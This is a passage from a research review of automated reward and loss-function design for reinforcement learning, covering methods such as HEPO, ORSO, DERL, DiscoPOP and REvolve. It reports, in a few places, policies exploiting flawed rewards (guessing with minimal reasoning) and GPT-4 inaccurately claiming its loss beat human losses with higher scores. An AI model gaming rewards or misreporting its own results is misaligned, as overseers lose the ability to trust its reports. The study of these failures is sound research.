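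A good shaping reward may not help much either. Gupta and colleagues prove that shaping leaves the expected update unchanged for a basic policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly. Shaping changes the total reward from any step onwards by an amount that depends only on the current state, so it gives no reason to prefer one action over another. It can also make the updates noisier, as it does in a one-step task when the potential is positive and more than twice as large as any available reward. PPO, the algorithm Eureka uses, is also a policy-gradient method, but it relies on learned value estimates too, so the proof doesn't carry over exactly.

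The original guarantee covers only potentials that depend on the state, and many human rewards also depend on the action. For CartPole, Gupta and colleagues wrote a human reward that gives a bonus whenever the agent's action matches a policy known to be good, and used it as a potential anyway. The agent scored 9 out of 500, but it scored 500 when the bonus favoured the actions of a bad policy. The same cancellation explains this reversal. From any step onwards, it leaves only the negative of the bonus for the current action, so the agent is penalised for taking the actions the bonus was meant to encourage.

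In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) used the reference rewards of IsaacGym and Dexterity as potentials and found no improvement over training on the task reward alone. They conclude that the guarantee rarely holds in practice. But the guarantee concerns the best policy, not the policy that a training run reaches, and a reward meant to be summed over steps may make a poor potential. The result is therefore weak evidence about potentials that a person designs for that purpose.

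### Learning the weight of the human reward

Another approach is to learn how much the human reward should count. An inner loop trains the policy on a mixture of the two rewards, and an outer loop changes the mixture to increase the task reward. AutoRL also tunes weights, but it trains a separate agent for each setting. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, adjust the weights during a single training run, and the weight can differ between states and actions. Their policy trains on

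task reward + z(*s*, *a*) × human reward,

where the outer loop learns the function z.

In the three-state example, a single weight *z* on the bonus gives 90 + 50*z* for going straight to the goal and 263.2*z* for going back and forth forever. The direct route is best as long as *z* is below about 0.42. If the agent always found the best route, the task reward would be 90 for every weight below that point and 0 for every weight above it, and the outer loop would have no slope to follow. The method relies on policies that choose partly at random and change gradually. Hu and colleagues can then use the chain rule,

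(change in task reward per change in *z*) = (change in task reward per change in policy) × (change in policy per change in *z*).

The first factor is the usual policy gradient. The second is harder to estimate because the weight affects the policy only through training. Two of their three methods estimate it by working out how a slightly different weight would have changed the latest policy update, or all the updates so far. The third, explicit mapping, makes the weights an input to the policy, so the policy depends on them directly.

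Hu and colleagues tested what happens when the human reward is misleading. In their CartPole task, the agent gets −1 when the pole falls, and an attempt lasts at most 200 steps. The harmful human reward subtracted 0.1 whenever the agent correctly reduced the pole's lean. Agents trained on the plain sum of the two rewards did poorly throughout. In the version with continuous actions, the two methods that trace policy updates reached about 180 steps, close to the result of PPO without any human reward, while explicit mapping reached 130. The learned weights were negative, so the outer loop had turned the penalty into a bonus. New agents that started with the learned weights learned faster and ended up better than PPO alone.

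This kind of bad advice is unusually easy to correct, because a penalty for exactly the right actions contains as much information as a reward for them. In a harder test, where the human reward was a random number between −1 and 1, the best result was about 170 steps with continuous actions and 150 with discrete ones. PPO alone reached about 180 and 170. The outer loop limited the damage, but leaving out the human reward would have been better.

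More flexible weights aren't always better. When the human reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, a single weight learned faster and did better than any of the three methods, but it did worse when the reward was helpful while the pole leaned right and harmful while the pole leaned left. Someone who suspects only that a term is too large or has the wrong sign may therefore need just one weight for it.

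Gupta and colleagues built a more flexible method, BARFI, which trains the policy on

φ₁(*s*, *a*) + φ₂(*s*) × task reward + φ₃(*s*) × human reward.

The term φ₁ lets the outer loop add a reward of its own. The outer loop also favors rewards that work with a small discount factor, because such rewards have to show quickly whether an action was good. Without this preference, ignoring the human reward completely could be an equally good solution. BARFI first trains for a while on the sum of the task reward and the unmodified human reward.

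The table compares BARFI with the plain sum and with potential-based shaping. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the partly useful reward favours high speed. A result of 0.99 is close to optimal.

| Method | CartPole, good advice | CartPole, bad advice | MountainCar, good advice | MountainCar, partly useful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
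| Plain sum | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based shaping | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI loses little when the advice is good and avoids most of the damage from bad advice. In the grid world, it learned to penalise the agent for entering the centre square. The CartPole result doesn't show how much of the recovery came from reweighting the human reward, because φ₁ could also have helped.

These methods rely on the task reward instead of the human reward, so they need the task reward to respond to changes in the policy. CartPole suits them because an untrained agent drops the pole in every attempt, so it gets feedback from the start. If a robot hand almost never succeeds, the outer loop has little to learn from, yet people most need to add their own reward on tasks like this. The outer loop also adds computation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*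 notes that if the outer loop compares separate training runs, random variation between them can make its signal hard to interpret.

### A language model for the terms, an optimiser for the weights

Tuning a reward's weights doesn't add missing terms, so a search may need to do both. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) describes URDP, in which a language model writes and refines the reward components in an outer loop and Bayesian optimisation sets their weights in an inner loop. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next one, favouring settings that look good or whose results are still uncertain. URDP also uses uncertainty estimates when generating components, to avoid redundant simulations.

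The CatchUnderarm revision, in which GPT-4's code did the opposite of its plan, is a good argument for this division. A numerical optimiser has no plan to mistranslate into code, and it could have tried both directions. A person's reward would also fit this design easily, since its terms could be the first components and its weights the first setting to test.

URDP relies on the score it optimises, and its inner loop is only as useful as the terms it receives. Training runs used to tune one set of terms can't be used to test another, so if the person's terms are wrong, careful tuning could delay their replacement.

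### Requiring an improvement on the human reward

HEPO, the method Lee and colleagues propose, trains on the human reward but also requires the policy to do at least as well at the task as a policy trained on the human reward alone. With *J* for the total task reward and *H* for the total human reward, the problem is

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H).

Here π is the policy HEPO returns and π_H is the reference policy, which is trained only on the human reward. HEPO trains both at the same time. Each collects half of the data and learns from all of it, so training two policies needs no extra simulation.

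To enforce the constraint, HEPO trains π on the reward

(1 + α) × task reward + human reward,

and after each round it changes α in proportion to J(π_H) − J(π), without letting it fall below zero. If π falls behind the reference policy, α rises. At α = 3, for example, the task reward counts four times as much as it does at α = 0. Once π is ahead, α falls again and the human reward regains its influence.

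Lee and colleagues tested HEPO with the unchanged reference rewards of all 29 IsaacGym and Dexterity tasks. A HEPO run had a 62 per cent chance of beating a run trained on the human reward alone, with a confidence interval entirely above 50 per cent. A fixed mixture of the two rewards did slightly worse than the human reward alone. So part of the shortfall of these human rewards comes from how training uses them, and a better training method can reduce it without a search for a new reward.

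HEPO helped more with less polished rewards. Twelve graduate students with varying experience each wrote a reward for the cabinet-opening task in a short time. One group developed their rewards with HEPO and the other with PPO, so that the full set would not favour either method. Lee and colleagues then trained policies with both methods on all twelve rewards. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is PPO with the benchmark's own reward, the middle half of the runs averaged 0.94 for HEPO and 0.44 for PPO. HEPO was clearly better on nine of the twelve rewards.

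Several of the students' rewards had the right terms but the wrong weights. One gave the action penalty a weight of 1, where the original reward uses 7.5. Two had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

The study covers only one task, and 0.94 may be less impressive than it sounds. The benchmark's reward for this task scored 0.12 in Chang and colleagues' tests, so a policy can match it without opening the cabinet reliably.

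The three-state example also shows a weakness in HEPO. A policy trained only on the human-written bonus goes back and forth forever and never earns the task reward, so the constraint sets a floor of zero, which every policy meets. Another endless loop therefore satisfies the constraint, and it has the highest sum of the two rewards.

An earlier method, EIPO, avoids this by requiring π to do at least as well as a policy trained only on the task reward. In the three-state example, that would rule out the loop. But on hard robotics tasks, a policy trained only on the task reward usually does much worse than one trained on the human reward, so EIPO's requirement is weaker than HEPO's on those tasks. EIPO did not outperform the human reward in Lee and colleagues' tests. The better choice depends on which reward the agent can learn more from. HEPO is also not guaranteed to reach the best policy.

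### Dividing the training among several rewards

*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) drops a poor reward early instead of repairing it. It starts with a set of candidate rewards and a separate policy for each. At each step, it picks one candidate, continues training its policy for about a hundredth of a normal training run, and measures the policy by the task reward. By contrast, Eureka trains each working candidate to the end, however badly it starts.

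Giving every turn to the early leader would favour rewards that learn fast and then stall. ORSO's best selection rule, D³RB, therefore trains the candidate with the lowest value of

d × √n,

where *n* is the number of turns the candidate has had and *d* estimates how far its results fall short. All candidates start with the same *d*, so they begin with equal turns. When a candidate's record is too far below the best one, its *d* doubles. It then reaches the same value of d√n with a quarter of the turns, so it gets about a quarter of the training.

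Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six IsaacGym tasks with 4, 8 or 16 candidates and enough simulation for 5, 10 or 15 full training runs. With the largest budget, ORSO's task reward was 56 per cent higher than that of a search that trains every candidate fully. With a budget of 10 or more runs, ORSO also outperformed the human reward on average. On a task with a four-legged robot, D³RB consistently found an effective reward among 96 candidates with a budget of only 15 full runs.

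GPT-4 wrote all of these candidates. The human rewards served only as a comparison, although the PPO settings had been tuned to them, as in Eureka. ORSO therefore provides no evidence that starting from a human reward helps. But a person could use ORSO to test a human reward of unknown quality by adding it to the set, since a poor reward would use up only a small part of the budget.

When ORSO needs new candidates, it asks GPT-4 to revise the current best reward for half of them and to write the other half from scratch. Zhang and colleagues chose this split to avoid overfitting to a reward that only looked good at first.

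ORSO needs a reliable task reward and at least one good reward in the set. Zhang and colleagues note that such a task reward is hard to write for some goals, such as making a robot walk with a "nice" gait. Their formal guarantee also assumes that the same candidate has the best cumulative record at every stage of training. A polished human reward could break this assumption if it does well early but then levels off, and a slower candidate overtakes it.

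### Treating the reward as evidence

All the methods so far need a task reward that is already correct. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, instead treats the written reward as evidence about the correct one. It assumes that designers try out a reward in the environments they have and keep one that leads to good behaviour there. The written reward is therefore strong evidence about situations that occurred in those environments but provides little evidence about anything else.

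In formal terms, the probability that a designer writes the reward *w̃* when the true reward is *w** is proportional to

exp(β × true reward earned by a policy that follows *w̃* in the training environment).

A larger β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the reward the person wrote.

Suppose a robot can cross a puddle or take a detour worth 4. Crossing is worth 5 if water is harmless and −5 if it damages the robot, and both possibilities seem equally likely at first. The designer chooses between a reward that makes the robot cross and one that makes it take the detour, and writes the first.

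If the training environment had a puddle, the designer's choice of reward is evidence about whether water is harmful. With β = 1, the designer would write that reward with probability 0.73 if water were harmless and about 0.0001 if it were harmful. The probability that water is harmful falls from one half to about 1 in 6,000, so the robot should cross.

If the training environment had no puddle, both rewards would have led to the same behaviour there, so the designer had no reason to prefer either, and the chance that water is harmful stays at one half. Crossing is now worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0 on average, so the robot should take the detour, even though crossing scores higher under the written reward.

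*Inverse Reward Design* uses the inferred uncertainty to make plans that avoid states where the true reward could be very different from the written one. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this approach reduced reward hacking in experiments, and suggests that the system could ask the user about the uncertain states. Ratner and colleagues combine the rewards a person wrote for different environments by multiplying their probabilities, assuming that the person designed each reward independently.

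Inverse reward design still assumes that the written reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains. The human reward for Kettle did not, at least in its logged run, so the method would infer that the designer didn't much want the kettle to reach the bucket. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes the true one, and the exact calculation is feasible only when the designer had a small number of rewards to choose from.

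Even a correctly inferred reward could be too sparse to train on, so in a reward search it would be more useful as part of the fitness function than as the first candidate.

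## Human starting points in the search for loss functions and language-model rewards

Researchers also run automated searches for *loss functions*, the formulas that a model is trained to minimise. In reinforcement learning, the loss determines how the agent's estimates change in response to reward. In the notation of the reward design problem, a search for a loss function changes the training procedure *A* but not the reward *R*. People have written many good loss functions, so researchers can start from one of them or from nothing.

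### Evolving a loss with and without a human one

The closest parallel to Eureka's experiment with human rewards is *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021), published two years earlier. It ran its search both from scratch and from DQN (deep Q-network), a well-known human-designed algorithm. DQN is a version of Q-learning in which a neural network computes the estimates Q(*s*, *a*). Its loss is δ², where δ is the usual Q-learning error, but with the next state's estimates taken from an older copy of the network.

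Each candidate loss is a program of up to 20 operations, such as addition or taking a maximum. The search trains agents with it on a few simple tasks and averages their reward over all of training, so a loss that helps agents learn faster scores higher. The search keeps 300 programs. It repeatedly draws 25 at random, copies the best one with a random change to one operation, and removes the oldest program whatever its score. The human loss therefore lasts only as long as its copies and descendants keep scoring highest among the programs drawn.

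The search from scratch begins with random programs. In the seeded search, the first seven operations compute the DQN loss and the rest are random. Later changes can replace any of these operations.

On two easy tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, the search from scratch found exactly the DQN loss, which is where a seeded search would start. With only the pole task, it found the same formula without the discount factor γ.

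Co-Reyes and colleagues compared the two starts on five harder tasks, with ten runs each. The seeded search improved faster and finished with 40 per cent higher performance. A search took about three days on 300 processors and evaluated about 20,000 programs. Performance hadn't reached its ceiling by then, so a longer search from scratch might have narrowed the gap.

The best-known product of the seeded searches is DQNReg, whose loss is

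δ² + 0.1 × Q(*s*, *a*).

The extra term pushes the estimates down. DQN tends to overestimate because the maximum of several noisy estimates is usually too high, while DQNReg underestimates. In the search that found it, DQNReg scored 3.907, 71 per cent higher than the plain DQN loss, which scored 2.28 and ranked 13,246th. The search had kept the whole human formula and added one small term. The next four programs in the ranking were also δ² plus a small multiple of Q.

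DQNReg also worked on tasks not used in the search. It did at least as well as DQN on nearly all of the other small tasks, and it beat DQN's published scores on four Atari games. On Road Runner, for example, it scored 65,516 against DQN's 39,544. Co-Reyes and colleagues tested only losses from seeded searches on new tasks. But one search from scratch had reproduced the DQN loss, so DQN's results also show how well the loss from that search generalises. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two searches used different training tasks.

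Starting from a human-written loss function didn't make the search reliable. Of ten further runs that began from DQN, only four reached the top score, and two of those found DQNReg.

This is the strongest evidence outside robotics that a human-written starting point helps, but it covers one good human loss and no bad ones. The search also changed programs at random, so the human loss was its only source of information about published algorithms. A language model has been trained on text about DQN, so showing it the loss would probably help less. Even the search from scratch had some human help, since people chose the list of operations. One operation multiplies a value by 0.1, which may be where the 0.1 in DQNReg comes from.

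### DiscoPOP and the recombination of human losses

Later searches used language models to propose the changes. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, searched for losses that train a language model on people's preferences. The data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as better. The losses depend on

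ρ = log [π(better) / π₀(better)] − log [π(worse) / π₀(worse)],

where π is the probability that the model gives an answer and π₀ is the same probability before this training. A positive ρ means that training has shifted the model towards the better answer. The standard human loss, DPO (direct preference optimisation), is

log(1 + exp(−βρ)),

which falls as ρ rises. The search kept the constant β at 0.05.

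Lu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with the code and scores of four human-written losses, including DPO and a *hinge* loss, max(0, 1 − βρ). GPT-4 then proposed new losses one at a time. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each loss and gave GPT-4 the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of ten. They tested about 100 losses.

The seven best all rescale or combine three established losses, namely the DPO loss, the hinge loss and the exponential loss exp(−βρ). The exponential loss was not in the prompt, so GPT-4 must have got it from elsewhere. The last column of the table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4's on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0. The standard error is about one point.

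| Loss | Built from | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Human-written | 7.888 | 11.2 |
| Hinge | Human-written | 7.881 | 10.7 |
| DBAQL | DPO and exponential | 7.978 | 10.7 |
| AQL | DPO and hinge | 7.953 | 11.1 |
| PADLL | DPO, rescaled | 7.941 | 14.1 |
| AQFL | DPO and hinge | 7.931 | 13.6 |
| CELL | DPO and exponential | 7.925 | 10.3 |
| DiscoPOP | DPO and exponential | 7.916 | 13.2 |
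| PFL | DPO and hinge | 7.900 | 8.2 |

DiscoPOP, the loss that Lu and colleagues recommend, is

(1 − w) × log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + w × exp(−βρ),

where the weight w rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as ρ increases and is one half at ρ = 0.

Both the DPO loss and the exponential loss fall as ρ rises, but at the β used in the search, their mixture rises between about ρ = −2.4 and ρ = 1.4. At ρ = 0 the DPO loss is 0.69 and the exponential loss is 1, and as ρ rises, weight moves from the DPO loss to the exponential loss, which raises the total. Training starts at ρ = 0, so DiscoPOP at first pushes the model slightly towards the worse answer.

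Lu and colleagues suggest that this bump could make training less sensitive to mislabelled pairs. In a test on film reviews, 1.35 per cent of the training pairs fell in this range, and the two answers in those pairs were unusually close in quality. The bump may also be an accident of mixing two formulas of different heights. Either way, a person would probably not have designed it, so a search can produce unfamiliar behaviour even when it combines only known parts.

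The ranking makes the gains look more certain than they are. On MT-Bench, the best discovered loss beat DPO by 0.090, but two models trained with DPO, one by Lu and colleagues and one publicly released, differed by 0.078. The best discovered loss also did slightly worse than DPO on AlpacaEval. DiscoPOP did better than DPO on AlpacaEval but about the same on a summarisation task. Lu and colleagues picked DiscoPOP out of the seven partly because it did well on these further tests, so its results there look somewhat better than they would on new tests.

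GPT-4's comments on its own search were sometimes wrong, as they also were in Eureka's CatchUnderarm example. GPT-4's first proposal added a margin to DPO and scored 7.71. GPT-4 then wrote that this loss had outperformed two of the human losses, although the prompt listed higher scores for both, 7.88 and 7.84.

DiscoPOP always began its search with human-written losses in the prompt, so it didn't test the effect of starting from them. A run without those losses, and without the prompt's instruction to refer to earlier literature, would show whether GPT-4 recombines known losses because it has just read them (anchoring) or because it already knows them.

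Other searches restrict the form of the loss instead of starting from examples. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) searches a family of functions with adjustable parameters, tunes those parameters on simulated robots in MuJoCo, and transfers the result to language models. It changes a different part of the loss than DiscoPOP does, so the two could be combined.

### Composing rewards from human terms

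Language models also learn to reason through reinforcement learning, where the search is again for a reward. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, divide these rewards into rules (such as a check of the final answer), learned models that predict a score, and a model's judgement of its own work. Rules are the easiest to search over because they are short programs.

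In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) built DERL, in which a small language model writes rewards for training a larger one. The small model can only use numbers and arithmetic to combine terms that people supply. For mathematics, the four terms check whether the answer is correct, whether it is in the required box, whether the text contains markers such as "Step 1", and whether the correct answer appears anywhere in it. For tasks that take many actions, one term records success and three give the average quality of the steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt.

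This approach resembles AutoRL, except that the proposer can also multiply and divide terms. Unlike GPT-4 in Eureka, the proposer itself learns. Each reward function it writes is used to train a separate model, and the proposer's own reward is that model's success rate on validation tasks.

Cheng and colleagues give the proposer no starting reward, but they compare the rewards it proposes with ones that a person might write from the same terms. The table shows success rates in per cent on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld and on the mathematics benchmark MATH. For the new kinds of task, they trained the model on four of ALFWorld's six categories and tested it on the other two.

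| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new kinds of task | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 59.1 |
| Equal average of all terms | 88.1 | 30.5 | 54.9 |
| DERL | 91.0 | 65.0 | 60.5 |

The equal average is a weak version of human design. RLVMR, an earlier method with a carefully hand-designed reward, reached 56.3 per cent on the new kinds of task, so DERL's advantage over good human work is much smaller than it appears from the table. DERL also needed 40 to 128 training runs to find its reward, in addition to the final run.

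Cheng and colleagues compared three reward proposers on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, giving each the same terms and number of training runs. DERL's final model answered 79.2 per cent of the problems correctly. The result was 77.2 per cent with a prompted GPT-4o, which saw the scores of its previous rewards but did not learn from them, and 76.5 per cent with random search.

DERL overtook GPT-4o despite a worse start. GPT-4o's first eight rewards trained models that averaged 76.9 per cent, against 75.1 for DERL's first eight. After seven rounds, GPT-4o was still at about 77, while DERL had risen to 78.3. Part of the early gap may be noise, because the random search's first batch averaged 76.1 with the same untrained proposer as DERL.

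Cheng and colleagues also gave DERL a faulty term by reversing the sign of the term for boxed answers, so that it penalised the correct format. The proposer learned to give it a negative weight, and the final accuracy was 77.8 per cent, compared with 78.4 per cent when the term was left out. So the search could repair a simple human mistake, but including the faulty term was no more useful than leaving it out. They never removed the term for a correct answer, which the search probably depends on most.

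The record of one ALFWorld search suggests that a human starting reward would have helped it avoid broken rewards but hardly raised its best score. Three of the first eight rewards scored zero, some because the code didn't run and at least one because it penalised success. By the fourth round every reward worked, and the average score had risen from 0.44 to 0.87. The best score barely changed, from 0.895 in the first round to 0.898 in the fourth. The search mostly learned to avoid broken rewards, and a human reward would have given it a working example from the start.

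### Adding to a human reward that the search can't change

A search can also keep a complete human reward and only add to it. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) does this with a three-billion-parameter language model and the GSM8K problems. Two human rewards check that the output has the right format. A third gives 3 points for a correct answer and fewer for near misses, and subtracts 1.5 for a wrong answer and 2.5 for a missing one.

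Another language model, Kimi K2, wrote 50 further rewards in five rounds and saw a ranking of the earlier ones before each new round. For every candidate, training used the sum

three human rewards + candidate reward,

and the software rejected any code that tried to replace a human reward. This is stricter than Eureka's human start, which the search can rewrite completely.

With the human rewards alone, the trained model answered 43.8 per cent of the test questions correctly. The best single addition raised this to 64.9 per cent, and five additions raised it to 66.0 per cent. The best addition gives up to 3 points for writing the reasoning on at least three separate lines, regardless of the answer. The human rewards already covered correctness, and additions that checked the answer again helped less. A search that must build on a human reward may therefore do best by rewarding what it leaves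 out.

Most additions to the human rewards had little effect. In every round, the average candidate performed about as well as the human rewards alone, though a few did far worse. One gave 5 points for a correct answer with very short reasoning. The model learned to write almost no reasoning and guess, and it answered 3 per cent of the questions correctly. Another penalised any mention of the correct answer in the reasoning, so the model learned to avoid the right number.

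Ahmadi and colleagues cite such failures as a reason to keep the human rewards always on. But the human rewards were on in all these runs and did not prevent the failures. Even when the code of a human reward is protected, a strong enough addition can outweigh the reward.

They also argue that the ranking shown to Kimi K2 causes the gain, since five additions drawn at random gave an accuracy of only 2.4 per cent. But that draw included the reward for very short reasoning, which is a better explanation for the low accuracy. A fair control would have used many random sets, or left out rewards that had already failed.

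Two other features of the experiment make the gain look larger. Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the candidates on the same test questions they used for the final results, although luck in that selection is unlikely to account for 22 points. They also counted an answer only if it appeared inside the required tags. For a model trained with three additions, a looser rule raised accuracy from 58.5 to 67.7 per cent, about level with the best model under the same rule. They don't report accuracy under the looser rule for the human rewards alone, so some of the 22 points may reflect better formatting rather than better reasoning.

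Neither this experiment nor DERL compares a search that starts from a human-written reward with one that doesn't. In DERL, the human-written terms define which rewards the search can express, and Ahmadi and colleagues never ran their search without the three human-written rewards. Their results show that a search can improve on simple human-written rewards, but not whether the search needed to start from them.

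### Grading rubrics

Many tasks for language models, such as writing a research report, have no single correct answer to check against. A common solution is to have another language model grade each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and to use the grade as the reward. Cheng and colleagues note that language models now revise rubrics in response to training results, much as they revise reward code.

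A person's rubric could therefore be the first candidate in a search. Testing whether this helps would require comparing three rubrics: the human rubric unchanged, one that a language model develops from scratch, and one that it develops from the human rubric. Each would be used to train the same model with the same judge, and both searches would get the same number of training runs. People would have to compare the trained models' answers without seeing the rubrics. If the judge instead scored the answers using each model's own rubric, a rubric that is easy to satisfy would look like a good one.

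## Human judgement during the search and the limits of the score

The fitness function determines which rewards a search keeps, regardless of who wrote the first one. If a revised reward trains a better-behaved policy that scores lower, Eureka drops it. People may therefore influence the result more by judging the trained policies, or by describing what is wrong with them, than by writing the first reward.

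### Comments on a running humanoid

Ma and colleagues tried human feedback in Eureka on a simulated humanoid that has to run as fast as possible. In each round, GPT-4 wrote one reward instead of 16, and a person watched the trained policy and wrote a comment that replaced the automatic reward reflection. Ma and colleagues kept the comments colloquial so that writing them would take no special expertise.

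GPT-4's first reward was forward speed minus penalties for energy use and for joints at their limits, with a fixed penalty for falling. Four comments followed.

| Round | The person's comment | Main changes in GPT-4's next reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The policy jumps forward from a squat | Rewards for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for jumping |
| 2 | It does a "duck walk", with alternating legs but a very low torso | Twice the reward for an upright torso, a penalty for a low torso and a reward for height |
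| 3 | It hops on one foot | Penalties for unequal use of the legs and for fast rotation |
| 4 | The penalty for a low torso has disappeared from the reward | The same penalty again |

The fitness function for this task is forward speed, so a squat jump and a run at the same speed get the same score. A person needed only a sentence or two to describe each fault.

The fourth comment is about the reward code, not the policy. GPT-4 had deleted the penalty for a low torso while fixing the hopping, and someone who only watched videos would not have noticed unless the duck walk came back. So at least once, the experiment relied on a person who could read the code. The same revision deleted the reward for height, which no later revision restored.

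Watching the policy was useful partly because the code may not have done what GPT-4 described. The term for alternating legs is the difference between the first two joint readings, but the observation code that Ma and colleagues print for this humanoid doesn't name the joints, so GPT-4 probably guessed which ones they were. The person could confirm from the video that the legs were alternating, whether or not this term was the cause.

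The human reward may also have helped this search. GPT-4's code takes inputs such as "death_cost" and "joints_at_limit_cost_scale", which do not appear in the printed observation code. They are probably parameters of the benchmark's own reward, which was either in GPT-4's prompt or in its training data.

Ma and colleagues then showed two videos, in random order, to 20 students who had not worked on the project and whose knowledge of reinforcement learning varied widely. One video showed the policy trained with comments, and the other showed the policy trained with Eureka's best ordinary reward. A large majority preferred the policy trained with comments, although it ran slightly slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

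The vote covers one pair of videos from one task, and the losing policy came from a search that selected for speed alone. A fitness function that also penalised unstable movement might have produced a policy the students liked just as much. Still, the search with comments trained only five rewards, compared with up to 80 in an ordinary Eureka search.

### People as the fitness function

The person in that experiment had no alternatives to choose from because each round produced only one reward, but in REvolve people choose between policies. Hazra and colleagues used it for three tasks in which good behaviour is hard to define: driving a car, running as a humanoid, and opening a door with a robot hand. Evaluators watch 30- to 40-second clips of two policies and pick the better one or declare a tie. They also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work, and GPT-4 receives this feedback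 when it revises the reward.

REvolve converts the choices into fitness scores with the Elo system, which chess uses to rank players. Every policy starts at 1500, gains points when evaluators prefer it and loses points when they don't. It gains more for beating a highly rated opponent. If policies A and B have ratings *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that evaluators prefer A is

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400)).

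For the final comparison, Hazra and colleagues recruited new evaluators to judge the best policy from each method. They ran both REvolve and Eureka in two versions, one using human feedback and the other using automatic statistics and a hand-designed fitness function.

| Source of the policy | Driving | Humanoid | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
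| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert's reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback raised the rating by an average of 80 points when the search method stayed the same, and a lead of that size corresponds to winning about 61 per cent of comparisons. Switching from Eureka to REvolve with the same feedback raised the rating by an average of 76 points. These averages are uncertain because Hazra and colleagues had the resources for only two runs of each search.

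The expert's reward came last even for driving. Hazra and colleagues had tuned the weights of that reward with an exhaustive search, which makes it a stronger human baseline than most benchmark rewards.

The searches with human feedback also did better on the hand-designed fitness function, which is surprising because only the automatic versions selected rewards by that function. The most likely reason is that the evaluators' comments gave GPT-4 more information than the automatic statistics, which for the humanoid consisted mainly of its speed. But the human versions changed both how the search selected rewards and what feedback GPT-4 received, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

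Another test by Hazra and colleagues suggests that a hand-designed score can miss large differences in performance. They used the best rewards to train new policies in a driving environment with heavier traffic, where an attempt lasts up to 1,000 steps. The human driver scored 0.75 and completed every attempt. REvolve's policy came close with 0.68, but its attempts ended after 135 steps on average. The score apparently depends more on how the car drives during an attempt than on how long the attempt lasts.

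Ten evaluators each compared 20 pairs of clips in every generation, for a total of 1,400 comparisons over seven generations. Watching the clips takes 12 to 16 hours, even if the two in each pair play side by side. For the driving task, the same seven generations took about 350 hours on 16 data-centre graphics processors. The viewing time is therefore short compared with the computing time, but the search can't continue until the evaluators have finished.

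### A model that picks and a person who comments

A search can save much of this time by having a model make the comparisons. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, did this for a realistic racing game. They compared their policies with GT Sophy, a racing agent that has beaten top human players. Experts had refined GT Sophy's reward function over a long period. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues' instruction was deliberately vague: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

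In each of four rounds, a language model writes ten rewards, from scratch or by revising the last winner, and the system trains policies on five of them. A model that can interpret video then compares every pair of policies, using the footage and numerical data from the race. The system ranks the policies from these comparisons, and a person comments only on the winner. The person therefore sees four of the 20 trained policies over the whole search.

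The researchers compared this system with a version that trains a single reward per round and one in which a language model writes the comments. They ran each version ten times and counted a final policy as acceptable if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Version | Acceptable final policies | Policies that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five policies per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
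| One policy per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five policies per round, model comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Replacing the person's comments cut the number of acceptable policies from ten to three. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand. A model picked the winner in both versions, so the difference must come from the comments. One of the researchers wrote all the comments, and those of a less expert player might not have helped as much.

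The model picked the same winner as experienced players in 74 per cent of pairs, almost as often as the players agreed with each other (79 per cent). When it had only the video, which was all the players needed, its agreement fell to 63 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. So the model seems to have relied mostly on the numbers, and it might do much worse on a task where the numbers leave out what matters.

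To save training runs, the search also filtered out candidates whose ranking of recorded behaviour disagreed with the model's earlier choices, as measured by Muslimani and colleagues' alignment coefficient. But the filter needed about 100 recorded choices to do clearly better than guessing, and a search collected at most 40.

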